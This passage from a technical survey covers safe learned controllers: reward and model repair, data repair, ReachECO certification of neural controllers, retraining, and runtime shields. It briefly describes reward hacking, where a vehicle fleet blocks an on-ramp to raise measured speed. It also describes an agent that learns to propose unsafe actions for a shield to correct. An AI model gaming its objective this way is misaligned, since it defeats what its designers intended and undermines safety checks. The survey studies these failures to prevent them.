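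Ghosh and colleagues propose a more general method for properties that cannot be reduced to one bad action. In their model of the expert, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. They multiply this probability by e^(−λ) for every rule the trajectory breaks, then estimate a new reward from the adjusted probabilities. With λ = 10, breaking one rule makes a trajectory about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest. The new reward is still a weighted sum of the same few features and may be unable to reproduce these probabilities, so the engineer has to verify the resulting policy separately. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) instead puts the model checker inside the learning procedure and uses the counterexamples it finds to guide further learning. In experiments on a set of benchmark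 tasks, this guaranteed safety and preserved performance.

### Repairing a reward from preferences

Engineers often write the reward by hand, and then there may be no formal rule that says what is wrong with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a fleet of automated vehicles that earns reward for the average speed on a motorway. The fleet learns to block the on-ramp so that no other cars can merge. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g(s, a, s′):

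1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers, and ask which run of each pair is better.
3. Fit g so that the better run in each pair gets the higher total reward. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, keep g close to zero. Where it does not, prefer to lower the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one.
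4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The method was tested on traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a small grid world. It matched or beat every rival method on all four, and every final policy did better than its reference policy. The preferences came from a simulation that used the true reward, since collecting enough of them from experts would have cost too much. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

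Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences that follow a particular rule, and they call this assumption strong for their own experiments. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem does not bound the probability of an accident, and matching the reward of a reference policy that sometimes crashes is a low standard.

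### A sensor network with too many attempts

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate model repair and data repair on nine wireless sensors in a 3 × 3 grid. A message starts at a node in the field and must reach the node that forwards it to the base station. Each node that receives the message either ignores it or tries to forward it to a neighbour. The property limits the expected number of forwarding attempts, and the transition probabilities come from recorded message traces.

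The learned model satisfies a limit of 100 attempts without any repair. It violates a limit of 40, but model repair corrects this by lowering the probability of ignoring a message by 0.045 in the rows nearest the field and the base station, and by 0.04 in the other nodes. For a limit of 19, the optimiser reports that the repair problem is infeasible.

The procedure then turns to data repair. In the traces, 40 per cent of forwarding attempts succeed and 60 per cent fail. If each failure gets weight p relative to a success, the learned probability of success is

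0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6p).

With p = 1, this is 0.4. The optimiser set p to 0.00001, which raises it to 0.999985. The 600 failures in 1,000 recorded attempts now count, in total, as 0.006 of a failure. Two further weights apply to a pair of nodes that ignored half their messages. The optimiser set these so that traces in which the node did not ignore the message count about 18.8 times as much as those in which it did, which reduces the learned probability of ignoring a message from 50 to about 5 per cent. The model learned from the reweighted data satisfies the limit of 19.

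### When a repair makes the model false

If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, a node needs 2.5 attempts on average to pass on a message. In the repaired model it needs only one, but the real network still needs 2.5 because its radios haven't changed.

Some transition probabilities are settings that the designer controls, while others describe the world. Changing a setting is a design change, which engineers can carry out on the machine. Changing a description only makes the model false, and the proof then applies to a network that doesn't exist. The same numbers look quite different when sorted this way:

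| Repair | Probability that changes | Before | After | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, limit of 40 | Ignoring a message | Learned value | 0.04 to 0.045 lower | Node software, if ignoring is a choice |
| Network, limit of 19 | Ignoring a message, two nodes | 0.50 | 0.05 | Node software, if ignoring is a choice |
| Network, limit of 19 | Success of a forwarding attempt | 0.40 | 0.999985 | Presumably the radio link |

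The repair for 40 attempts is a sound design change if the nodes ignore messages because they are programmed to. If they ignore messages because their memory is full or their batteries are low, it has the same fault as the repair for 19 attempts.

An earlier workshop paper contains a clearer case of a design change. Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, repair a Markov chain that represents a car controller's own choices when it comes up behind a slow car. The property requires the controller to slow down with probability above 0.8. With two adjustable parameters, this probability is

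0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q − 2pq.

The optimiser's solution, p = 0.361 and q = 0.060, raises it from about 0.18 to 0.80. An engineer can program the new probabilities directly into the controller, as with the policy repairs in the previous section.

*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* separates two problems that correspond to this distinction. Feasibility means checking whether some parameter value satisfies the property, and region verification means checking whether every value in a given region does. Feasibility suits a setting, because the engineer can choose the value that works. Region verification suits an uncertain fact about the world, like the interval check on the ball's movements in the previous section. For the sensor network, a useful repair would find probabilities of ignoring a message that meet the limit for every plausible success rate of the radios, say from 0.35 to 0.45,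 whereas data repair treats the success rate as a value to choose.

Ghosh and colleagues' method gives the user some protection against this. The user again decides which transitions are controllable, and in the network they allowed model repair to change only the probabilities of ignoring a message. The user can also mark data points as reliable, which fixes their weights at 1. *Stabilization and Fault-Tolerance in Presence of Unchangeable Environment Actions* (2015) makes a stricter rule part of the problem itself. A repair may not add or remove transitions that belong to the environment, such as the effect of a heat source.

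For model repair, this answers the objection, provided the user marks the transitions correctly. In the network example, however, data repair bypassed the marking by changing the success rate of forwarding, which model repair had treated as fixed. If the engineers had marked the failed attempts as reliable, data repair could have changed only how often two nodes ignore messages. Model repair had already failed to reach 19 by adjusting this across the whole network, so data repair would have failed too, unless a cap on the size of the changes caused the earlier failure. That failure would have been more useful, because the engineers would have learned that they need better radios or a different layout.

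Small changes to transition probabilities can add up along a path, as estimation errors do. If two successive transitions each go from 0.5 to 0.6, the path's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a change of 0.11 for an ε of 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in stating that if no transition probability changes by more than ε, the probability of any path changes by at most ε. This weakens another possible defence of repair, that small repairs keep the model close to the truth. Even if the bound held, it would be too loose to be reassuring for data repair, which moved one probability by almost 0.6.

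Ghosh and colleagues intend data repair for noisy data, where deleting a corrupt record makes the model more accurate. But their optimiser chooses which records to drop by finding the least change to the data that makes the model satisfy the property, without checking whether those records are corrupt. If the property is about safety, the dropped records will tend to be records of failures. For example, suppose a car has 100 recorded braking tests, five of them on ice. If the icy stops make the car fail its safety check, data repair will delete them first. SRI International also lists ways of cleaning data that do not depend on the property, such as removing outliers, filtering the data with a physical model and looking for maliciously inserted records. These methods give an engineer a reason to believe that a record is wrong before dropping it. When the machine's real behaviour contradicts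 the model, the model should be updated to match.

### Repairing demonstrations

The objection is much weaker when the data are demonstrations for the controller to imitate. SRI International's patent applies data repair to the car behind a slow vehicle, this time requiring the car to slow down with probability below 0.1. The dataset contains eight weighted driving traces. The optimiser keeps three of them in full, including the two ordinary lane changes, and 18 per cent of the most common trace, in which the car slows down. It discards almost all of the other four. By the printed weights, this removes about 37 per cent of the data and lowers the probability of slowing down to 0.098. If the user limits it to dropping less than 20 per cent of the data, no solution exists.

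Here too, the optimiser removes the traces that conflict with the property. But these traces record how a simulated car drove, so a controller trained on the remaining ones will actually slow down less often. The repair changes the driving that the controller imitates without misrepresenting the road. It can still be a bad idea, since a car that rarely slows behind a slow vehicle needs room in the next lane.

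In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) correct faulty demonstrations instead of dropping them. They write the specification as a temporal behavior tree, which combines temporal-logic formulas into sequences, parallel tasks and fallbacks. For each demonstration that violates the specification, an optimiser computes the closest trajectory of the same length that satisfies it and obeys a model of the robot's motion.

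*Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) introduced the repair method. It requires each state to follow from the last by a linear equation, and it sets upper and lower limits on the control input. If a car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², a repaired drive can brake earlier than the original but not harder than that limit. If the recorded drive starts 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, no repair exists, because the car is already in the losing set. The limits prevent the optimiser from producing a drive that needs better brakes, whereas data repair produced data that implied better radios. This protection depends on the accuracy of the motion model, and Puranic and colleagues use an approximate one.

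The exact optimisation problem is slow to solve, taking over 2,000 seconds for a 1,014-entry trace of a drone landing on a ship. Schirmer and colleagues cut this to under 30 seconds by repairing only the segments that violate the specification. A second method decides in advance the choices that the specification leaves open, such as when the drone must reach a position. It repaired a trace of more than 25,000 entries in under ten minutes.

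Puranic and colleagues then use the repaired trajectories to guide reinforcement learning. They define a potential F that is high near positions on the repaired trajectories and low far from them. At each step, they add γF(next position) − F(current position) to the reward. They tested this in simulation with 50 demonstrations per task:

| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 10 × 10 grid | Reward without the added guidance | Faster learning and better final performance |
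| One robot avoiding obstacles | Reward designed by an expert | Both always reach the goal, with similar cost rates |
| Two robots avoiding obstacles | Reward designed by an expert | Both always reach the goals, with a 47 per cent lower cost rate for the repaired demonstrations |

The cost counts collisions and entries into hazard areas, so the two robots still violated the safety requirement, though less often. The obstacles also move between episodes, so a safe position in one layout may be inside an obstacle in another.

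As Puranic and colleagues point out, this form of added reward does not change which policies are optimal. This preserves the original task, but a policy that is unsafe and optimal under the original reward also stays optimal, despite the repaired demonstrations. The demonstrations help the agent find good behaviour sooner. The safety requirement has to come from the original reward, which here measures how well the robot satisfies the specification.

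Ghosh and colleagues check the model learned from the repaired data, so their guarantee covers the result of learning, to the extent that the model is accurate. Puranic and colleagues guarantee that each repaired trajectory satisfies the specification, but they do not verify the policy that the agent learns using those trajectories. Filtering demonstrations has the same limit. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that handle objects, measures the damage in each demonstration so that engineers can exclude the harmful ones. A controller trained only on the remaining safe demonstrations can still do damage in situations they do not cover.

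## Repairing a neural controller after its safety proof fails

A controller trained on repaired data or a repaired reward still needs checking. If the controller is a neural network that reads continuous measurements, a model checker has no finite Markov chain to analyze, so engineers can use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the controlled system can reach. The controller is safe if this set does not overlap the unsafe set. If the sets overlap, the proof fails, and the engineers need to know which of the controller's decisions to change.

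Kresse and colleagues introduce ReachECO, an algorithm that uses the failed proof to find these decisions, changes them and then completes the proof. "ECO" stands for "engineering change order", a chip designer's term for a small correction to a finished circuit.

### Following boxes of states through the control loop

With an ordinary neural network, the analysis must bound the network's output over whole ranges of inputs, which is slow and imprecise. Kresse and colleagues avoid this by using differentiable weightless controllers. These learn by gradient descent like other networks, but they use only the results of comparing each measurement with fixed thresholds. The thresholds divide the state space into rectangular cells, and the controller picks the same action everywhere in a cell.

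The analysis starts with boxes that cover all permitted starting states, each inside a single cell. For each box, it computes a bound that contains every state in which the system can end the control cycle. It also bounds every state the system can pass through during the cycle, to detect crashes between two decisions. The analysis then cuts the resulting boxes along the cell borders and repeats the calculation for the next cycle.

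The car from the first section has brakes of 5 m/s² and makes ten decisions a second. If it starts a cycle in the box with distances from 41 to 42 metres and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s, and the controller brakes fully, it ends the cycle between 39.0 and 40.1 metres from the wall, at 18.5 to 19.5 m/s. The new box includes a car at 39.0 metres and 18.5 m/s, which is impossible because only a car that started at 20 m/s gets that close, and it is still doing 19.5. A bound that includes unreachable states is called an over-approximation. Over many cycles the excess can build up until the boxes touch the unsafe set, even though the car never does. A certificate is therefore reliable, but a failure to certify does not prove that the controller is unsafe.

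The controller is safe for H cycles if no box touches the unsafe set in that time. If all the boxes of one cycle also lie inside those of the previous cycle, the system cannot reach any new states, and the certificate holds indefinitely.

### Searching backwards for an earlier action

Suppose the car's controller starts to brake at 38 metres when travelling at 20 m/s. The car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, 31 cycles later, so a repair has to go back more than 30 cycles. ReachECO does this as follows:

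1. Move all boxes forward by one control cycle under the current controller.
2. If every box stays clear of the unsafe set and of all states already known to be losing, continue with the next cycle. Stop when the boxes reach nothing new or the analysis arrives at its time limit.
3. Otherwise, look for a different action in each failing box. The action must be safe, and every box it can lead to must also have a safe action, for as many cycles as the search requires. At first this is one cycle.
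4. If no such action exists, go back to the box one cycle earlier and require safety for one cycle more. If even a starting box has no safe continuation, report "unknown".
5. Once every failure has a safe continuation, let a solver choose one action per cell that repairs all the failures together.
6. Return to the earliest cycle that the changes affect, and continue from there.

Step 5 is necessary because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. For each failure, the search keeps every safe continuation it has found. Among the combinations that work, the solver gives priority to those close to the original controller. If none works, the algorithm goes further back in time for some failures.

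During the search, ReachECO also builds part of the losing set, which saves a great deal of work later. When every action it considers in a box leads only to losing states, it adds the box to the set. If the algorithm had the car's whole losing set, it would detect the failure as soon as the car crossed the 40-metre line and could correct it by changing a single action.

The result is a patch that adds a correction to the original controller's output:

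π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q.

Here g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells, the controller's output does not change. The patch works like a shield computed in advance, so the machine does not need to analyze safety while it runs.

### Soundness, termination and completeness

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems. One is a soundness theorem: if ReachECO returns a controller with a certificate for H cycles, no run from the permitted starting states enters the unsafe set during those cycles. This guarantee requires the bounds to contain everything the real system can do. A poor search cannot invalidate it, because the algorithm rechecks the repaired controller from the start of any part that a change could affect.

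The termination theorem guarantees that ReachECO ends with either a certified controller or "unknown", assuming finitely many cells, actions and cycles, and a solver that always finds a joint repair if one exists. Roughly, this is because each repair rules out the controller that has just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers. But the cruise-control benchmark described below has 6,724 cells, each of which can keep its original action or use one of 11 replacements. The number of possible controllers therefore has more than 7,000 digits, so the theorem rules out an endless loop but gives no useful limit on the running time.

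The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO returns a certified controller, though possibly a different one, if some controller with the same cells would pass the same box analysis from every starting box and the search considers that controller's actions. A result of "unknown" can therefore mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the search left out the right action. Trying every action would remove the second possibility, but Kresse and colleagues call this "largely aspirational" because there can be so many actions.

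None of the theorems guarantees a smallest possible repair. Finding one is NP-complete even in much simpler finite games, so the solver searches for improvements for up to 60 seconds and then returns the best solution it has found.

### Cruise control

In the first benchmark, a car must not hit the car ahead, which drives at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, each of which collided in 12 to 33 per cent of its 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them as safe for unlimited time. The starting states included about 96 per cent of those in which the car is less than 100 metres behind and closing in but can still avoid a collision.

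With the exact losing set supplied, the repair raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. The reward favours gentle control and deducts 2,000 points for a collision. If the already safe runs earned about as much before the repair as after it, the colliding runs must have averaged between −1,950 and −1,925 points for each of the five controllers. Avoiding collisions therefore explains almost all of the gain, and there is no sign that the repair improved the driving in other ways.

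The repair time depended heavily on what the algorithm knew about the losing set. For distances up to 30 metres, the average times for verification and repair together were:

| Losing set | Actions tried | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set only, nothing added | 11 | 163 s |
| Built up during the search | 11 | 29 s |
| Part of it computed beforehand | 11 | 11 s |
| Built up during the search | Full braking only | 5 s |
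| Known exactly | 11 | 3 s |

For distances up to 100 metres, the search without the exact losing set had to look 11 or more cycles ahead. With 11 possible actions in each cycle, 11 cycles give about 285 billion sequences, so trying them all was infeasible. The version that tried only full braking took 19 seconds, and the one with the exact losing set took two. Both versions depend on the engineer's knowledge of the problem. In cruise control, braking is the obvious escape manoeuvre, but the controller of a machine with less obvious ones would be harder to repair.

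The benchmark is also easier than real driving. It allows a relative acceleration of up to 100 m/s², roughly ten times what a car's brakes can deliver, so a car closing at 20 m/s can avoid a collision within two metres. The certificate for unlimited time holds only if the car ahead never brakes.

### Docking a spacecraft

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must approach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit, which falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the dock. The benchmark has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The analysis must follow the boxes for more than 850 one-second cycles. No entry in a 2025 competition between verification tools certified the benchmark's full starting region, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region.

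ReachECO certified that all three controllers keep the spacecraft safe until it docks, taking between 15 minutes and just over an hour for each. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. Before repair, the third broke the speed limit in 24 per cent of sampled runs from the starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells.

These are less than a thousandth of one per cent of the controller's roughly 689 million cells, but the percentage understates the size of the repair because most of the cells play no part in docking. In hardware, the patch for the third controller needed about 6,400 logic elements, almost as many as the controller itself. A simpler patch, covering every cell from which the spacecraft could break the limit, would have needed at least 120,000. The reachability analysis avoids most of this by identifying which of those cells the spacecraft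 can actually enter.

Kresse and colleagues supplied the search with a backup controller that steers towards the dock at 0.15 m/s. As with full braking, the algorithm did not have to find a safe manoeuvre itself.

### A car with no observed failures

The third benchmark is a car that must steer past two obstacles. Its controller completed 1,000 sampled runs without a failure, but the reachability analysis found that the boxes overlapped the unsafe set after three cycles. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells, after which the controller passed.

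One explanation is that the sample missed a rare failure. By the rule of thumb in the first section, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells, so the sample contained little evidence about those cells.

The other explanation is that the original controller was safe and the bounds were too loose. The analysis assumes the car could move in any direction at its top speed within each short time segment, although a real car moves only where it is pointing. At 1 m/s, segments of a tenth of a second add ten centimetres to every side of the bounding box. The analysis repeats any failed check with segments a tenth as long, which cuts this margin to one centimetre, but the boxes also grow from one cycle to the next.

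The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, as Kresse and colleagues acknowledge. A single simulated crash from the failing region would prove that the original controller was unsafe, and a successful proof with smaller boxes would show that it was safe, but they report neither. The result does show that a small change can be enough to turn a controller with good test results into one with a safety proof, and the change had very little downside even if it was unnecessary.

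### Retraining and its side effects

The usual alternative to a patch is to train the controller further. Kresse and colleagues tested this on cruise control with STLGym, a method that turns a temporal-logic formula into a reward. Signal temporal logic gives each trajectory a robustness score, which measures how far it is from violating the formula. For cruise control, the score is the trajectory's smallest distance to the car ahead. They fine-tuned the controller in five runs with this score as the reward, each for 200,000 steps, as many as in the original training. At all ten checkpoints of every run, the controller still collided in some tests that started close to the losing set. In some runs, its original reward also fell substantially.

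This comparison is not quite like for like, since the fine-tuned controller was an ordinary neural network instead of the type that ReachECO repairs. A second form of retraining used a verifier to find failing states, labelled them with full braking, mixed them with 100,000 safe examples and repeated the process until the proof succeeded. It did produce certified controllers, but it needed the exact losing set and changed far more of their behaviour:

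| Method | Controller type | Exact losing set needed | Certified | Share of states with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, all actions | Weightless | Yes, at this range | Yes | 8% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | Weightless | No | Yes | 13% |
| Retraining on verifier's failures | Weightless | Yes | Yes | 97% |
| Retraining on verifier's failures | Ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 48% |
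| Fine-tuning with STLGym | Ordinary network | No | No | 41% |

REASSURE, a patching method for ordinary networks, changed only 1.2 per cent of states. But it started from a safer controller, and the verifier could not handle the patched network, so there was no safety certificate.

Retraining can change a controller's actions without harm, but it can also break something that used to work. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) require that a repair avoid such breakage. They divide the starting states into regions and run a verifier on each. Their algorithm then makes random changes to the network's weights to improve the robustness scores in a failing region. It rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail, and a penalty discourages changes that bring such a run close to failure. Finally,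 the verifier checks every region again.

They tested it on an underwater vehicle that must stay within a certain distance of a pipe, and on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. After each repair, every region that had previously passed the verifier still passed.

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
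| Regions in total | 2,000 | 900 |
| Verified before repair | 141 | 366 |
| Verified after repair | 173 | 469 |
| With sampled failures before repair | 896 | 523 |
| With sampled failures after repair | 166 | 410 |
| Failing regions repaired | 730 (81%) | 123 (24%) |

Most of the repairs to the underwater vehicle are unproven. The number of verified regions rose by only 32, so at least 698 of the 730 repaired regions count as repaired because 100 sampled runs from each succeeded. For the mountain car, the algorithm repaired 123 failing regions, but the number of failing regions fell by only 113, so ten others must have started to fail as a side effect. The algorithm did not protect these ten because they had passed the sampling test but not the verifier.

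Other methods lost many more of the existing safety proofs. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, a later comparison on the same two problems, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) found that one version of STLGym repaired 24 per cent of the mountain car's failing regions but lost the proofs for 89 per cent of the verified ones. Two methods that imitate a model-based controller lost about 90 per cent. These two methods had very little to learn from, since the model-based controller had succeeded from only two of 8,173 failing starting states.

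### Learning from interventions

The methods so far look for failures before the controller goes into use. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) instead collect them during operation. They pair the learned controller with a safety controller that uses a model to look several steps ahead and takes over when it predicts a violation. Each intervention becomes a training example, and they retrain the network until the safety controller no longer intervenes in the sampled runs.

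One reason for doing this is that a network that has learned to avoid the danger can drive without the safety controller's delay. In their driving simulation, the car needs a new command every 0.03 seconds. The network computes one in 0.0003 seconds, but the safety controller takes 0.39 seconds, 13 times the time available.

However, copying the interventions can make the controller worse at its task. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the performance loss from the interventions, which grows with the square of the task's length when several interventions per run are likely. They therefore add a second stage that moves the safe trajectories closer to what the original controller would have done, while keeping them safe in the model.

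Zhou and colleagues tested both repaired networks on a simulated car that skids on a frictionless patch in a roundabout and has to return to its lane within five seconds. Both networks managed this without the safety controller. The simple repair averaged 7.5 m/s and the version with the second stage averaged 7.9, against a target of 8. When they removed the patch, the simple repair still steered inwards at that spot and briefly left the lane on the other side, while the second version stayed in its lane.

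The evidence of safety is weak. In the skidding test, each round of retraining used ten runs. Even if the runs were independent, ten without an intervention would be consistent with a true intervention rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The safety controller's model of the car was also approximate.

Sometimes engineers have only one recorded failure and cannot look inside the controller. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) treats such a controller as a table that maps small ranges of inputs to outputs. It uses a simulator to search for a minimal set of entries that caused the failure, meaning that different outputs there would have prevented it. If the search succeeds, the new outputs repair the run. The guarantee covers only that run's starting state, whereas ReachECO covers a whole region of starting states.

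### Repairing one counterexample after another

Many repair methods alternate between finding counterexamples (starting states that lead to a violation) and changing the controller to remove them. If a complete verifier finds no more counterexamples, the controller is safe. But each change can create new ones, so the process may never end.

To check whether a change to a neural controller removes a counterexample, the repair algorithm has to simulate the whole run, and gradients calculated through hundreds of successive decisions can become too large to be useful. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes replacing the simulation with a safety critic, a second network that predicts the smallest safety margin in the rest of the run. The repair then maximizes reward, subject to the critic predicting a margin of at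 least zero at every known counterexample.

The critic can be wrong, so Boetius and Leue repair it too, by training it to give a negative value to each known counterexample. Once the controller has changed, the old failures no longer count as counterexamples, and the critic may stop giving them negative values. The next repair can then restore the original controller, creating a loop. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well the critic would work in practice.

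Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, have put a similar loop into practice for a different type of controller. Theirs adds up the scores that many decision trees give to each action, and picks the action with the highest total. The loop has four parts:

1. Fuzzing, a method of automated testing, generates runs that end in failure.
2. Fault analysis finds the decision on each run that could take the system from a safe state into the losing set.
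3. A solver makes the smallest change to the trees' scores that stops the controller from choosing the faulty actions.
4. When the first two parts find no new faults, a verifier looks for any remaining unsafe run.

Each state uses only one leaf, or end point, of each tree. The solver can therefore correct a decision by changing a few leaf values, whereas in a neural network any weight might affect the decision. The correction also changes the decisions for other states that share those leaves, so it often repairs similar faults. The loop keeps all earlier faults as constraints, which prevents them from returning.

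Given unlimited time and memory, the loop always ends with a safe controller if the state space is finite and a safe controller exists. Across 13 planning problems, with very few exceptions, the loop substantially reduced the number of starting states from which the controller was unsafe, without making the controller reach its goal less often. Cascioli and colleagues could verify only some of the final controllers because the verifier often ran out of time. In one problem, however, the verifier found unsafe runs that fuzzing had missed.

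### Small systems with known dynamics

ReachECO's benchmarks have two or four state variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. At the resolution of the docking controller, a drone with 12 state variables would have more than 10²⁶ cells. The algorithm processes only the cells that the system can reach, but their number generally grows quickly too. Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important challenge for future work.

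Each benchmark also needs its own formulas for the bounds. The cruise control bounds follow from constant-acceleration mechanics, the docking bounds use the exact solution of a linear equation, and the steering car bounds use the car's top speed in each time segment. Kresse and colleagues used generative AI to help derive the first versions of the bounds between control steps, then reviewed them. An error in one of these formulas could invalidate the certificate without causing any visible problem in the repair.

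Finally, the analysis treats the equations of motion as exact. For example, the docking model assumes the spacecraft has a constant mass of 12 kilograms, although a real one gets lighter as it burns fuel. Engineers could allow for a range of masses, or for errors in the measured position, by enlarging the boxes at every cycle. Larger boxes reach more cells and overlap the unsafe set sooner, so ReachECO would have to change more of the controller and more often end with "unknown".

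## Blocking unsafe actions while an agent trains

Unlike these repairs, a shield protects the machine while the agent is still learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017) compute the shield before training from a temporal-logic safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield should enforce the specification throughout training and operation, and otherwise restrict the agent as little as possible. Both aims depend on knowing the losing set, which contains the states from which a crash is unavoidable. A shield that underestimates this set lets the agent enter some of those states, and one that overestimates it blocks harmless actions.

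### Finding the losing set by elimination

Consider a car on a line of cells, d cells from a wall, with a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if that takes it more than d cells. To find the losing set, an algorithm starts with all states and repeatedly removes those in which every action leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed:

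1. At v = 3 the car can slow only to 2, so it must crash at once if d is 0 or 1. At v = 2 it can slow only to 1, so it must crash at once if d = 0. The algorithm removes these three states.
2. At d = 2 and v = 3, full braking takes the car to d = 0 and v = 2, which is no longer available. Holding speed causes an immediate crash. The algorithm removes this state too.
3. Every other state still has a safe action. From d = 3 and v = 3, for example, the car can brake to d = 1 and v = 2, then to d = 0 and v = 1, and then stop. The algorithm ends.

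The remaining states are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, because a car that brakes at every step moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on until it stops. This sum is the grid version of the braking distance v²/(2B).

The shield allows an action if it leads to one of the remaining states. At d = 5 and v = 2, it forbids speeding up, because the car would arrive at d = 2 and v = 3. At d = 6 and v = 2, it allows the same action, which leads to d = 3 and v = 3.

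### A game against the environment

In this example, the car's action alone determines the next state. Usually the environment also influences it, and the shield's model lists what the environment may do without giving probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the model permits, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if it never violates the specification. Elimination works as before, except that an action now counts as safe only if every possible response from the environment leads to a remaining state.

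Suppose slippery ground can carry the car one extra cell in any step in which it moves. At v = 2, braking to 1 can now take two cells, so the car needs d ≥ 2. At v = 3, braking to 2 can take three cells and must leave another two, so the car needs d ≥ 5. Speeding up from 2 to 3 now requires nine cells instead of six, and the shield enforces this even if the car rarely slips.

A specification can also depend on the past. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The algorithm turns this specification into an automaton that tracks how recently the valve moved, and combines it with a second automaton that describes the possible water levels. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve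 when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to two litres a second can flow in, and three seconds of inflow could take the level past 99, the highest safe level in the model.

The model must allow everything the real environment can do, but it can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. For the tank, it omits the heater's energy consumption, which the agent has to learn to minimise. The amount of computation needed to build a shield therefore depends on the specification and the simplified model rather than on the full system, which can be much larger.

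Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and all observations so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The actual environment may be less dangerous. On a dry road, for example, the shield for slippery ground would still stop the car from speeding up at eight cells.

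### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. Aircraft engineers use a similar arrangement, called run-time assurance. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent does not need any information about the shield. If the agent ranks several actions instead of proposing one, the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action.

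When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the engineer has to decide what reward to assign to the agent's original proposal. The engineer can penalize the proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned, but in the second case the agent may learn to keep proposing unsafe actions and let the shield correct them. Even with penalties, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so this type of shield has to stay in place after training.

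The shield and the environment together form a new MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges with a shield. This holds if the agent can observe the shield's state, such as how recently the valve moved, and the rule for choosing replacement actions stays the same throughout training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect of the shield |
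|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Hit no walls; stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Hit neither the walls nor a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, better path in one version |
| Car circling a block | Hit no walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | Not reported | No violations, similar score |
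| Water tank | Keep the level within limits; hold each valve position for three seconds | Under 1 s | Same optimal policy, found sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The faster learning on the grids comes partly from extra updates, since an agent that ranks three actions can learn about up to four actions from one step. On the 15 × 9 grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path.

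The shields had unusually good information. On both grids, the model described the environment exactly. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state. A shield on a real machine has to rely on sensors. The driving example is more encouraging, because its shield received only a list of the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. This coarse information is enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn by 7.5 degrees per step, so it can turn parallel to a wall ahead within about 23 pixels.

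### Barrier functions and backup policies

For a machine with continuous states and actions, engineers often use a control barrier function h instead of a table of safe states. It is positive inside a set of states in which the machine can remain safe, and zero on the edge of that set. The filter permits an action if

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If the agent's proposal fails the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

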